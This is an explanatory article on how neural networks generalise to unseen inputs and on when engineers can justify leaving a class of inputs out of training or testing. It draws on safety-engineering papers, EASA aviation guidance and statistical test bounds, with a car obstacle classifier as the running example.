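# How neural networks handle unseen inputs, and when a class of inputs can safely be ignored

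## What generalisation means and why no data set covers every input

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine which output it gives for each input. The input, such as a photograph, goes in as a long list of numbers. The network multiplies, adds and rescales these through several layers of simple steps to produce an output, such as a label or a steering angle. A large network has billions of parameters, and nobody sets them by hand. Engineers collect examples, usually inputs paired with the outputs they want, and run a procedure called training, which changes the parameters a little at a time until the network's outputs on the examples come close to the wanted ones.

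Engineers tune a network's parameters on a set of examples called the training data. They keep a separate set, the test data, and use it only to measure the finished network. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, defines a machine learning model in its 2024 concept paper as "a parameterised function that maps inputs to outputs". The network's response to a new input therefore depends on parameters tuned on the training data.

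Generalisation means acceptable behaviour on inputs outside the training data. Without it, a pedestrian detector would be useless, because the pedestrians on the road are not the ones in its training photographs. Generalisation also matters for safety. Condurache's *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning* lists nine safety concerns about machine learning, including bad labels and rare events missing from the data, and traces eight of them to factors that control generalisation. Engineers have to decide what to assume about inputs nobody has tried, and whether they can safely leave a whole class of inputs, such as all night-time images with snow, out of training or testing.

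### The size of the input space

The input space is the set of all inputs a network could receive. For all but toy problems, it is extremely large. A common exercise in machine learning is to recognise handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. If every pixel is either black or white, there are 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. A computer that had checked a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^27 of them.

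With 256 shades of grey per pixel, the count rises to 256^784. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) gives this number as the reason for studying a coarse summary of the input space. The summary merges the pixels into 16 square blocks, each either dark or bright, which leaves 65,536 patterns, few enough to run through one by one. However, two quite different digits can fall into the same pattern. For ordinary photographs, *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) puts the number of possible greyscale images with a million pixels at 256^1,000,000, compared with roughly 10^78 atoms in the universe.

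Nearly all of these images are meaningless speckle, which a digit reader doesn't need to handle. But even without them, the number of images is unmanageably large. Flipping any five of the 784 pixels in a readable 7 almost always leaves a readable 7, and there are more than two trillion ways to choose those five pixels.

The Ising model from physics shows how quickly listing every input becomes impossible as inputs grow. The model is a square grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, whose energy depends on how many neighbours point the same way. *Deep neural networks for direct, featureless learning through observation* (2017) describes networks that predict this energy from the arrangement of the magnets. A 4 by 4 grid has 65,536 arrangements, so one can measure accuracy over all of them. An 8 by 8 grid has about 10^19, which is too many to list. A network trained on 100,000 of those,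 well under one in a hundred trillion, predicted the right energy for 99.922 percent of 50,000 arrangements kept out of training. In the few failures, it was off by a single energy level.

The small grid doesn't require learning, because anyone who has all 65,536 arrangements with their energies can look up the answer without error. A network is useful only when nobody can write such a table, so it will be used on inputs that nobody has checked. The result for the large grid is impressive, but that problem has a short exact rule behind it, and 50,000 random arrangements of 64 magnets will almost certainly not include the one in which all of them point up. A network can be highly accurate on a sample and still fail on any particular input outside it.

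### Generalisation error

Since nobody can check every input, engineers ask how often the network will be wrong in use. That depends on the operating distribution: how often each input occurs in actual use. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, define the generalisation error of a classifier as a sum over the whole input space:

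generalisation error = Σ p(x) × e(x)

Here x runs through every possible input, p(x) is the probability that x is the next input in use, and e(x) is 1 if the network's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose there are only three inputs, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. A network that gets only the rarest input wrong has a generalisation error of 0.01, while one that gets only the most common input wrong has an error of 0.90, although both fail on one input in three. The share of the input space that a network gets wrong therefore matters very little by itself. A digit reader could give nonsense on practically all of the 2^784 possible images and still have an error near zero, provided those images never turn up in use.

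Zhao and colleagues equate this quantity with the probability of failure on demand, a measure in the safety standard IEC 61508. A demand is an occasion on which a system has to act. The traditional example is a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, which is idle until something goes wrong. For an image classifier, every picture from the camera is a demand. Equating the two turns a machine learning score into a measure for which safety engineers already set targets, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

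However, the probability in the formula comes only from the choice of input. A network with fixed parameters always gives the same output for the same input, so if it fails on an image once, it will fail on that image every time. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, calls such behaviour systematic, and proves the same equality between generalisation error and failure probability for yes-or-no classifiers. Pai also notes that nobody can determine the true failure probability, because nobody knows the operating distribution exactly. Engineers can only estimate this probability from test data, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the test data match actual use.

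The formula also assumes that each input has one right answer. Where two people would label the same image differently, no classifier can remove all the error. The formula also counts all mistakes equally. A follow-up paper, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), renames the measure the "probability of misclassification per input". In its example of a traffic-light reader, labelling a red light green is a safety-critical error, and other mistakes are performance issues. An error of 1 percent could consist entirely of either kind, so for a safety argument one would want to sum only the dangerous mistakes.

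### Correct and acceptable outputs

An incorrect output can be harmless, and many requirements allow more than one output. An output is acceptable if it meets the stated requirement. For example, if a car is required to brake for people, labelling a pedestrian "cyclist" is incorrect but acceptable, as long as the car brakes for both.

Pai gives an aviation example of the gap between correct and acceptable results. A camera on a taxiing aircraft feeds a network that looks for No Entry signs near restricted areas. The network processes 12 images on the way to a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. Of the 4,096 possible patterns of hits and misses, one is correct throughout and 2,510 are acceptable.

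This slack lowers the accuracy the network needs on each image. The safety target in the example allows the system to overlook a sign in at most 2 taxi operations out of 10,000. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten meets that target if the 12 results are independent, because seven or more misses out of 12 would then happen about 5 times in 100,000. But 12 pictures of the same sign taken within a few seconds may not give independent results. If low sun or a splash of mud causes the network to miss the sign in one image, it may well cause a miss in the next eleven. In the worst case, the network is either right on all 12 images or wrong on all 12, and the system overlooks one sign in ten.

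The same formula works for acceptability if e(x) is 1 when the output is unacceptable. A looser requirement can lower the sum but never raise it, so it helps to check what the task actually requires before collecting more data.

### Why data alone cannot settle the unseen inputs

Training data do not determine the right output for inputs they leave out, as a very small example shows. In *ECE595 / STAT598*, a machine learning course at Purdue University, Chan (2020) considers a function that takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns yes or no. There are eight possible combinations of inputs, and the training data give the output for six.

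| Input | Answer in the data | Rule: exactly one 1 | Rule: an odd number of 1s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | no | no | no |
| 001 | yes | yes | yes |
| 010 | yes | yes | yes |
| 011 | no | no | no |
| 100 | yes | yes | yes |
| 101 | no | no | no |
| 110 | unknown | no | no |
| 111 | unknown | no | yes |

Both rules fit the data perfectly but give different outputs for 111. Two more functions fit just as well, one that returns yes for both missing inputs and one that returns yes for 110 but no for 111. Nothing in the six observed rows favours any of the four.

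If all four functions are equally likely to be the truth, any guess about the two missing rows agrees with one function on both rows, with two functions on one row, and with one function on neither. On average you get one of the two rows right, so no method of guessing does better than flipping a coin. Each further unobserved row doubles the number of functions that fit the data, and the table for a black-and-white digit image has 2^784 rows.

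Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version, one of a family of results now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Loosely speaking, if any two learning algorithms are compared only on inputs outside the training data, each has the lower error under as many possible truths as the other. For example, the standard technique of cross-validation holds back parts of the training data in turn and picks the method that predicts them best. Over all possible truths, even picking the method that predicts them worst would give the lower error just as often. A low error on the training data, a large training set and a restricted type of function together still don't guarantee a low error on other inputs.

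Learning works in practice, although people sometimes read the theorem as a proof that it cannot. The theorem averages over all possible truths with equal weight, but real problems are not all equally likely. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that the theorems do not recommend equal weights. They show that an algorithm's success depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it is used on. He also warns, about the companion theorems for search algorithms, that unequal likelihoods do not by themselves favour any particular algorithm. The same is true of learning, so someone still has to argue that the likely problems are the ones on which the algorithm does well.

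Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) object to the sceptical reading's premise that a learning algorithm receives only data. They argue that many standard algorithms also need a model in every application, which expresses what the user takes the problem to be like, and that one can justify the algorithm relative to that model. The user still has to make an assumption, but people can write it down and debate it, which is probably the more useful view for an engineer.

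Preferring the simplest rule that fits, which is the usual answer, also relies on an unstated assumption. *7.6 Limitations*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, shows that simplicity depends on how one describes the inputs. For example, the three original inputs can be replaced with three new ones that carry the same information, the first of which is 1 whenever an odd number of the originals are 1. The odd-number rule from the table, which takes a big decision tree to write in the old description, then becomes "the first input is 1". The textbook treats this as a fairly minor problem because people have settled on descriptions, such as grids of pixels, with which learning tends to succeed, but that success then depends partly on the choice of description.

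Lin and colleagues use physics to explain why the assumptions behind neural networks so often hold. Images and sounds come from structured physical processes, in which nearby things affect each other more than distant ones and an object remains the same object when it moves across the frame. The data people care about are therefore a tiny fraction of all possible data, and that fraction resembles the one neural networks handle well. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) also appeals to facts about the world, in particular the statistical regularities of natural images, but holds that the real puzzle is how training finds the right functions. Both papers explain why learning from photographs is possible at all, but an engineer couldn't use either to determine whether a particular network can recognise a deer in fog.

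Every claim about an unseen input depends on an assumption about either the function to be learned or the source of the inputs. Statistical bounds on generalisation error, for example, assume that the test inputs and the inputs met in operation come from the same source.

### Three kinds of unseen input

How strong the assumption must be depends on how the new input differs from the old ones. Suppose a car has a camera and a network that classifies the obstacle ahead as one of 10 types: pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist, car, lorry, dog, deer, traffic cone, fallen branch or cardboard box. The engineers describe the scene by six kinds of weather (clear, overcast, rain, fog, snow, hail), four light levels (daylight, dusk, street-lit night, unlit night) and five road surfaces (asphalt, concrete, cobbles, gravel, packed earth). That gives 10 × 6 × 4 × 5 = 1,200 combinations. The training data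 contain images of 400 of them, so the combination coverage, the share of possible combinations that appear in the data, is one third. Every type, weather, light level and surface appears somewhere in the training data, but ten well-chosen combinations would be enough to achieve that.

If the training data include photographs of deer on asphalt in the rain at dusk, a new photograph of a different deer in those conditions is a new draw from the same distribution. This is the mildest kind of unseen input and the only kind covered by EASA's definition of generalisation capability, which restricts unseen data to the distribution of the training data.

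One of the 800 missing combinations might be a deer in fog, on cobbles, on an unlit night. The training images include deer, fog, cobbles and unlit nights, but never all four together. Correct behaviour on such novel combinations is called compositional generalisation. Expecting it requires assuming that what the network learned about deer in other scenes carries over to this one.

A sandstorm would be outside the range that training covered, and so would rain twice as heavy as any in the data. A kangaroo is also outside that range, but it is a harder case because none of the 10 labels is correct for it. One of the labels may still be acceptable. For example, if the car stops for deer, labelling the kangaroo "deer" would make the car stop.

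*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) uses these kinds of test sets: one of images split off at random, one of new combinations and one of values beyond a threshold. It adds a fourth set of values that fall inside the training range but were left out of training, as if training had included light and heavy rain but no moderate rain. Performance fell sharply on every set except the random one.

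EASA, the aviation regulator, defines two related terms, but neither quite covers novel combinations. An edge case is rare on one parameter of the system's operating conditions, and a corner case is rare on at least two, each considered separately. Even if lorries, gravel roads and rain are not rare individually, the training data can lack a lorry on a gravel road in the rain, and a search for rare values would miss that combination.

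The three kinds can overlap, and the count of 400 out of 1,200 does not show why the other combinations are missing. If the engineers took a large random sample of real driving, most of the missing combinations are rare, and each is also a new draw from the same distribution. If they drove around one town from May to September, the data lacks whole seasons that the car will meet every year. This second case is a distribution shift, a difference between the distribution of the data and the operating distribution. Covering a combination does not mean it has been checked, because each of the 1,200 is a class of inputs with more possible images than anyone could list.

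The formula for generalisation error shows how much the 800 missing combinations could matter. Suppose they make up 2 percent of actual driving, and that the network is wrong on 0.5 percent of images from the 400 combinations in the training data and on 30 percent of images from the rest. The generalisation error is 0.98 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.0109, or about 1.1 percent. More than half of the mistakes come from the missing combinations, and a test set limited to the other 400 would give an error of 0.5 percent. In practice the engineers would not know the 30 percent figure. If they know nothing about how the network behaves on the missing combinations, the error could be anywhere from 0.49 to 2.49 percent. To narrow that range, they need either images of those combinations or good reasons to leave some of them out.

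## Six grounds for leaving a class of inputs out

The harm from a class of inputs is the product of how often the class occurs, how often the network's output on it is unacceptable, and how much damage each unacceptable output does. Engineers can leave the class out of training or testing if they can show that this harm is zero or small enough. The table lists six grounds for concluding that it is, with an example of each for the obstacle classifier.

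| Ground | Example | What must be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The class cannot occur | Gravel roads, for cars that stay inside a port with only asphalt roads | A physical limit or an enforced restriction keeps these inputs from the network |
| Any output is acceptable | Everything the camera records while the car is parked | All ten labels lead to acceptable behaviour |
| The risk is tolerable | A deer in fog, on cobbles, on an unlit night | Frequency × failure probability × harm stays below an agreed limit |
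| Tested members stand for the class | Lorries in colours missing from the test images | The network handles untested members as it handles the tested ones |
| A proof covers the class | All images within two grey levels per pixel of a given photograph | The proof is valid for the network in the car, and its definition of the class fits reality |
| A monitor recognises the class and a fallback takes over | Sandstorms | The monitor reacts in time, and the fallback is safe in those conditions |

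An engineer can argue for any of the first three rows without knowing how the network behaves on the class. The failure rate is irrelevant if the class never occurs or if no output can do harm, and a risk calculation can assume the network always fails. Arguing for the other rows takes evidence about the network or the monitor, which is usually harder to get.

### Classes that cannot occur

Some inputs can be left out because they are physically impossible. A camera that stores each pixel in 8 bits cannot deliver a brightness of 300, because 8 bits can only represent values from 0 to 255. The sun is never directly overhead outside the tropics, so a car that stays in Europe will not encounter a pedestrian lit by the sun from straight above.

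Restrictions on use usually exclude far more. If an operator runs the cars only inside a fenced port where every road is asphalt, the engineers can leave out the other four surfaces, which account for 960 of the 1,200 combinations. They no longer need to photograph those combinations, but the safety argument now depends on the fence, which has to stay effective for as long as the cars run. If workers dig up a road to mend a pipe and fill the trench with gravel, the cars will meet a class of inputs that the engineers had ruled out.

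An enforced restriction, such as a lockout that prevents drivers from switching the system on below 5 °C, gives much better grounds for leaving out falling snow than an instruction in the owner's manual not to use the system in snow, because some drivers will ignore the manual. The lockout can still fail if the temperature sensor does.

The claim also has to hold for the signal that reaches the network, which can differ from the scene in front of the car. A loose cable can fill a July image with white specks that look like a blizzard. A cracked lens, a frozen frame or a bug in the image-resizing software can also produce inputs that no real scene would.

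Never having seen a kind of input is a much weaker reason to leave it out than knowing it can't occur. A year of recordings without hail shows that hail is rare where the cars drove. That may support an argument that the risk is tolerable, but it doesn't justify leaving hail out as impossible.

### Classes on which any output is acceptable

Designers of digital circuits call an input pattern a don't-care condition if they allow the circuit to output anything for it. For example, a common way of storing a decimal digit uses four bits, from 0000 for 0 to 1001 for 9. Four bits have 16 patterns, so six of them stand for no digit. Suppose a circuit has to output "yes" for 8 and 9 and "no" for the other digits. If it must also output "no" for the six spare patterns, it has to check that the first bit is 1 and that the second and third are 0. If the designer marks the spare patterns as don't-cares,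 the circuit only has to check the first bit.

The simpler circuit still produces an output for the spare patterns. It outputs "yes" for 1100, which is not a digit. Designers use the term both for patterns that never arrive and for patterns whose output nobody uses. Only the second use fits this ground, because a pattern that never arrives is one that cannot occur.

Circuit designers have learned to check their don't-cares after finishing a design. A counter that steps through ten states using four bits has six unused states, and electrical noise can put it into one of them when the power comes on. In a careless design, the counter then cycles through unused states forever. A designer can check where six states lead in a few minutes. For a neural network, every input outside the training data is in effect a don't-care during training, and there are far too many to check.

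For the obstacle classifier, images from a parked car are don't-cares if every part of the car that receives the labels ignores them while the car is parked. If the manufacturer later adds a feature that warns passengers not to open a door when a cyclist is coming, a wrong label can lead to an injury, even though the network and the images haven't changed. Engineers who rely on this ground therefore have to recheck it whenever something else in the car changes.

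A weaker version of this ground is more common. If the car brakes for everything except cardboard boxes, any label but "cardboard box" is acceptable for a fallen branch. In hail, then, the engineers don't need to worry about whether the network confuses branches with deer, but they still need evidence that it doesn't mistake branches for boxes.

### Classes whose risk is tolerable

Most classes can occur, and for most of them some outputs are harmful. Safety engineers then turn to risk assessment, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes as evaluating the likelihood and consequences of hazards to decide which safeguards come first. For a class of inputs, the likelihood has two parts:

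risk = frequency of the class × probability of failure on it × harm per failure

Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 cars on the road and each meets 5,000 obstacles a year, which makes 50 million encounters. Five of them involve a deer on an unlit cobbled road on a foggy night. Nobody knows how often the network fails on such a deer, so the engineers assume that it always does. If a collision costs €6,000 on average, the risk is 5 × 1 × €6,000 = €30,000 a year, or €3 per car. The manufacturer might accept that risk and collect no images of deer in these conditions.

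For pedestrians in the same conditions and at the same frequency, the worst-case assumption gives five people run over every year, which no sensible limit would allow. The engineers then need evidence that the failure probability is very low, and estimating small failure rates takes a lot of data. How they draw the classes also matters, because if they treated everything on foggy, unlit cobbles as one class and used the average harm per collision, that average could hide a few deaths among many minor accidents.

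Drawing the classes too finely causes the opposite problem. The 800 combinations missing from the training data make up 2 percent of driving, or a million encounters a year for this fleet. Each combination accounts for an average of 1,250 encounters a year, or one in 40,000 of all encounters. Nearly all of them look negligible individually, but at the 30 percent error rate assumed earlier, together they produce 300,000 wrong labels a year. Any set of inputs can look negligible if it is divided finely enough, so the limit has to apply to the total risk of everything the engineers leave out.

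The failure probability is the easiest of the three factors to bound, because it cannot exceed 1. The frequency is harder to estimate reliably. Cars that recorded data from May to September will give a poor estimate for snow, and people can also change the frequency on purpose. If teenagers discover that a particular cardboard cut-out makes the cars brake hard, a one-in-a-billion input can become a daily one. The harm per failure can also be misjudged, because every car runs the same network. One bank of fog could cause a hundred cars to fail on the same evening, and a pile-up may be much worse than a hundred separate dents.

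Unknown failures are easier to accept when people can correct them quickly. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care instead about average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Engineers then don't have to foresee every unfamiliar input. When a new kind arrives, the system makes some mistakes, people supply the right outputs, and retraining brings the average back up.

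Suppose the obstacle classifier only sorted drivers' holiday videos by what appears in them. If a new combination turned up 1,250 times a year and retraining took a month, about 100 clips would be misfiled before the fix. Average performance is a good standard for that product, but not for braking, where a single error could cause a collision with a pedestrian that retraining cannot undo.

Christiano used the low-stakes case to separate the problem of choosing a good training objective from the problem of preventing rare disasters, and did not claim that all uses of AI are low-stakes. It is also not enough that each mistake does little harm. Somebody has to notice the mistakes, which is unlikely if a wrong label is just stored in a database. Retraining has to keep up with new kinds of input. The number of decisions affected also has to be small, so the requirement isn't met if thousands of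 cars make the same mistake on the same day, even if each decision is trivial.

### Tests, proofs and fallbacks

When the risk is too high to ignore, engineers need to know something about how the system will behave. Nearly all testing assumes that the tested members of a class represent the rest. If the network correctly labels 500 photographs of red, blue and green lorries, the engineers may decide not to test yellow ones, assuming that colour doesn't affect the label. This assumption can fail when a property that rarely matters becomes important, as when a white lorry blends into a bright sky. Novel combinations require a stronger assumption, because images of deer in fog and images of deer on cobbles would have to represent deer in fog on cobbles.

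A proof covers every member of a class, including those nobody has photographed, but it requires a mathematical definition of the class, such as "all images within two grey levels per pixel of this photograph". Nobody has such a definition for "all images of deer in fog". Engineers can write a formula that adds artificial fog to photographs and prove something about the results, but they then have to argue that real fog looks like the artificial fog. A proof also applies only to the exact network it describes, so it does not cover a version whose parameters have been rounded to fit a cheaper chip.

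The remaining ground is a runtime monitor, which checks inputs or outputs during operation and can reject them. When it rejects an input, the system switches to a fallback, such as stopping or asking a person. A car that recognises a sandstorm and pulls over doesn't need a network that can label obstacles in one. However, a monitor that uses the same camera may miss the same things as the network, and a car standing still in thick dust may get hit from behind. This ground also saves less work than the others, because the monitor must still be tested on sandstorms even if the network isn't trained on them.

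### Writing the domain down

To use any of these grounds, engineers have to write down the conditions in which the system should work. This description is called the operational design domain. For the obstacle classifier, it could begin with the lists of weather, light levels and road surfaces, then add limits such as "visibility of at least 50 metres".

Aviation engineers have long recorded the operating conditions of aircraft, but EASA considers that practice too informal for machine learning and its usual level of detail too coarse for selecting training data. In its concept paper, EASA therefore asks for an operational domain that describes the conditions for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain for the part that contains the learned model. "Flies in rain" may be enough for an aircraft, but whoever collects images for its camera needs to know how heavy the rain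 is and how often drops land on the lens. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that carmakers use "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle. The term can therefore refer to different documents in the two industries.

Werner and colleagues also note that EASA sets objectives for these descriptions without specifying how to meet them. They propose a process that starts with the users and their tasks, including scenarios in which the system is outside its intended conditions. Engineers then tabulate the conditions for the whole system, divide the system into functions to identify those that use machine learning, and list the parameters of each learned part, with ranges and distributions. Werner and colleagues tried this on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress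 large tables of manoeuvres. The resulting domain was more detailed than earlier ones for the same task, which makes omissions less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Comparing a data set with the written domain is also difficult. In *MLEAP*, a research project commissioned by EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tested ways of judging whether data are complete and representative. They identified more than fifteen factors that influence the answer, and no method they tried could isolate even a subset of them. According to the project's 2024 summary, all the methods help to organise the work but "remain fuzzy" and need careful analysis by experts.

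The written domain does not by itself justify leaving out a class of inputs. If it excludes sandstorms, the engineers still have to explain why a sandstorm cannot reach the car, or what the car will do if one does.

### What can turn up in operation

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues sort the data a system can encounter into six categories. They describe a domain by three groups of parameters: the surroundings, such as temperature and rain; the operation of the aircraft, such as altitude and speed; and the health of the system, such as whether a sensor has failed. The lists for the obstacle classifier cover the surroundings but leave out the car's speed and the state of its lens.

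Their example is a flight envelope, the set of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft may fly. Speed is measured in Mach, the true airspeed divided by the local speed of sound. A component containing a learned model handles part of the take-off, at Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The designers have too little take-off data from below sea level, so they restrict the learned model itself to 0 feet and above. The examples in the table refer to that smaller domain.

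| Category | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Data on the boundary, with exactly one parameter at an extreme | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Corner case | Data at a corner, where extremes of several parameters meet | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Outlier | Data outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Faulty data that an error has moved inside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, recorded as 2,000 ft |
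| Novelty | Data inside the written domain only because the description lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, with air temperature missing from the description |

An input's category depends on which part of the system is being considered. Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level is an outlier for the learned model but a legitimate corner case for the component around it. That component must therefore keep such take-offs away from the model and handle them another way. Take-offs from below sea level can't be left out as impossible, since Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, one of the busiest in Europe, lies about 11 feet below sea level.

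Some corners of the domain are infeasible. Kaakai and colleagues give Mach 0 at 15,000 feet as an example, because no runway exists at that altitude. The claim that this class cannot occur depends on where people have built airports. Daocheng Yading in China, the highest civil airport, is only about 500 feet lower.

The upper speed limit is less secure. Heavy aircraft, such as cargo aircraft, often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers meant to exclude these aircraft, somebody has to make sure no airline installs the system in one. If they forgot about them, the requirement is wrong, and the actual operating domain extends to Mach 0.5. A reader can't tell from the written limit whether the exclusion was deliberate or an oversight.

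A monitor that compares each input with the written limits can detect an outlier but not an inlier, such as a false reading of 2,000 feet, which is an ordinary altitude. The learned model may then produce a control value suited to the wrong altitude. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing independent sources, such as a second altimeter that doesn't share the faulty software.

Novelty is the most troublesome category for anyone who wants to leave inputs out. In the flight example, the designers described the domain by altitude and Mach number and forgot air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a warm day. At Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet, the learned model produces a response that would suit Mach 0.225. These numbers are illustrative, since temperature alone would have to rise by about 200 °C to shift the Mach number that far. Altitude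 and Mach number are both well inside their limits, so a domain check detects no problem.

The obstacle classifier has the same weakness. Suppose its training data include pedestrians on asphalt at dusk in clear weather, but every image shows a dry road. After a shower the sky clears, and the wet asphalt reflects a low sun straight into the camera. This still counts as a familiar combination, because the lists don't include whether the road is wet. If the engineers add "wet or dry" to the description, the number of combinations doubles to 2,400. Combination coverage then falls from one third to one sixth, although the data and the network haven't changed, because it is measured only against the combinations that someone has listed.

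Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring may not detect novelty, because designers who could detect it would already have made the relevant feature a parameter. This argument is convincing for a model that receives only altitude and Mach number, since neither reveals the temperature, but less convincing for one that receives camera images. The glare on a wet road is in the pixels even if nobody has named it, so a monitor that looks for unusual images might catch it. Kaakai and colleagues accept that checking outputs can help when the error produces a value outside the permitted range.

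Engineers discover missing parameters through testing, domain reviews, or experience in service. When they add a parameter or change a range, some of their earlier arguments for leaving inputs out may no longer hold.

### Treating inputs outside the domain as faults

The written domain will probably be incomplete, so it makes sense to plan for inputs outside it. *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (Kurd and Kelly, 2003) proposed four criteria for using a neural network where its failure could endanger people. At the time, neural networks in such settings were mostly used only for advice, because nobody had made a convincing argument that they were safe enough to do more.

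Kurd and Kelly's criterion G2 requires the network to represent the desired function correctly. The network may represent only part of that function, which they consider more realistic, if the engineers can identify and deal with all the hazards for that part. G3 requires predictable and repeatable behaviour, so that further learning does not make correct outputs wrong. G4 requires the network to tolerate faults in its inputs, and G5 requires it not to produce hazardous outputs.

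In G4, Kurd and Kelly define a fault as an input outside the specified set. Engineers normally assume that faults will happen. They design aircraft to cope with broken sensors, and on this definition they should treat a sandstorm outside the specified set the same way. The network has to detect and suppress such an input, or enter a safe state.

They call G4 optional, depending on the application. That seems reasonable only if the engineers have one of the other grounds for ignoring each class outside the specified set. In the fenced port, for instance, the engineers could skip a detector for gravel roads if they trusted the fence and the road crews.

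G5 applies regardless of the quality of the input, and Kurd and Kelly suggest meeting it by monitoring or limiting the outputs. This works well for a network that produces a steering angle, because engineers can forbid sharp turns at high speed. It does little for the obstacle classifier, because "cardboard box" is a permitted label and engineers cannot use output limits to detect that the object in front of the car is a child.

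### Where the aviation rules stand

Aviation regulators have begun to turn these ideas into rules. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. It covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Public comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to them.

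The proposal is a general framework, and a second proposal will adapt it to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that EASA planned to issue the second proposal in 2026. EASA has also drafted a third version of its guidance, the concept paper, which is open for comment until 12 August 2026. The draft adds what EASA (2026) calls advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Such a system cannot fall back on asking the pilot.

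In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists questions to ask anyone seeking approval for an AI system. They include where the boundaries of the intended operational domain lie, what people should not use the system for, and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The answers would reveal many exclusions, but an applicant who forgot a parameter might leave it out of the answers too.

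The detailed engineering standard is also still a draft. A EUROCAE working group, *WG-114*, is preparing it as ED-324 with the American standards organisation SAE. EUROCAE, the European body that writes technical standards for aviation equipment, aims to publish the standard on 31 December 2026 and the supporting information and worked use cases in June 2027. Kaakai, one of the group's chairs, and colleagues wrote their six categories as reference terms for this standard. In 2023 they noted that existing aviation standards had no process for checking how well the evidence covers a learned component's domain.

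MAA (2025), interim advice from Britain's military regulator, recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training, within a defined operational design domain. It also notes that designers can arrange the rest of the system so that less depends on the AI. For civil aircraft in Europe, EASA can use its concept paper in individual certification projects until formal rules exist. For now, an applicant who wants to leave out a class of inputs has to persuade the regulator case by case.

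## Statistical guarantees for inputs drawn from the same source

When new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, engineers can use statistics to put an upper limit on a network's failure rate, such as one failure per thousand inputs, even if they don't understand how the network works.

### Tests without failures

The simplest method is a held-out test. Engineers draw n inputs at random from the operating distribution, run the finished network on them and count the failures. Suppose they find none. If the network's true failure rate is p, it passes one random test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely, so the engineers can rule out every p at which a clean run would have had less than a 5 percent chance. The borderline value satisfies

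(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the engineers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

The 95 percent confidence means that a network with a failure rate above 0.1 percent has less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. It doesn't mean that a network that passed has a 95 percent chance of having a failure rate of 0.1 percent or lower, because that chance also depends on how many bad networks people submit for testing.

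If some tests fail, the engineers set the limit at the largest failure rate p that would still give a 5 percent chance of seeing that few failures or fewer. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit from 0.10 to 0.16 percent, and five failures raise it to 0.35 percent. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, note that no tighter limit is possible, because this calculation finds the exact value of the highest failure rate compatible with the test results.

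The tests have to be independent. If the 3,000 images are 30 nearly identical frames from each of 100 drives, the engineers have only about 100 independent tests, and the limit is 3 percent. The test images also have to come from the operating distribution. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, calls this "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data.

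### Rare classes hidden in the average

A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the average failure rate over all inputs, but a network can stay within that bound while failing on every member of a rare class. Suppose people on crutches make up one in 10,000 of the obstacles a car meets. The probability that a test of 3,000 random obstacles includes nobody on crutches is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74 percent, and in that case the engineers would learn nothing about this class.

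If the network failed on everyone with crutches, its overall failure rate would rise by 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of the limit. The fleet from the previous section meets 50 million obstacles a year, so this would mean 5,000 failures a year on people who can't move away quickly.

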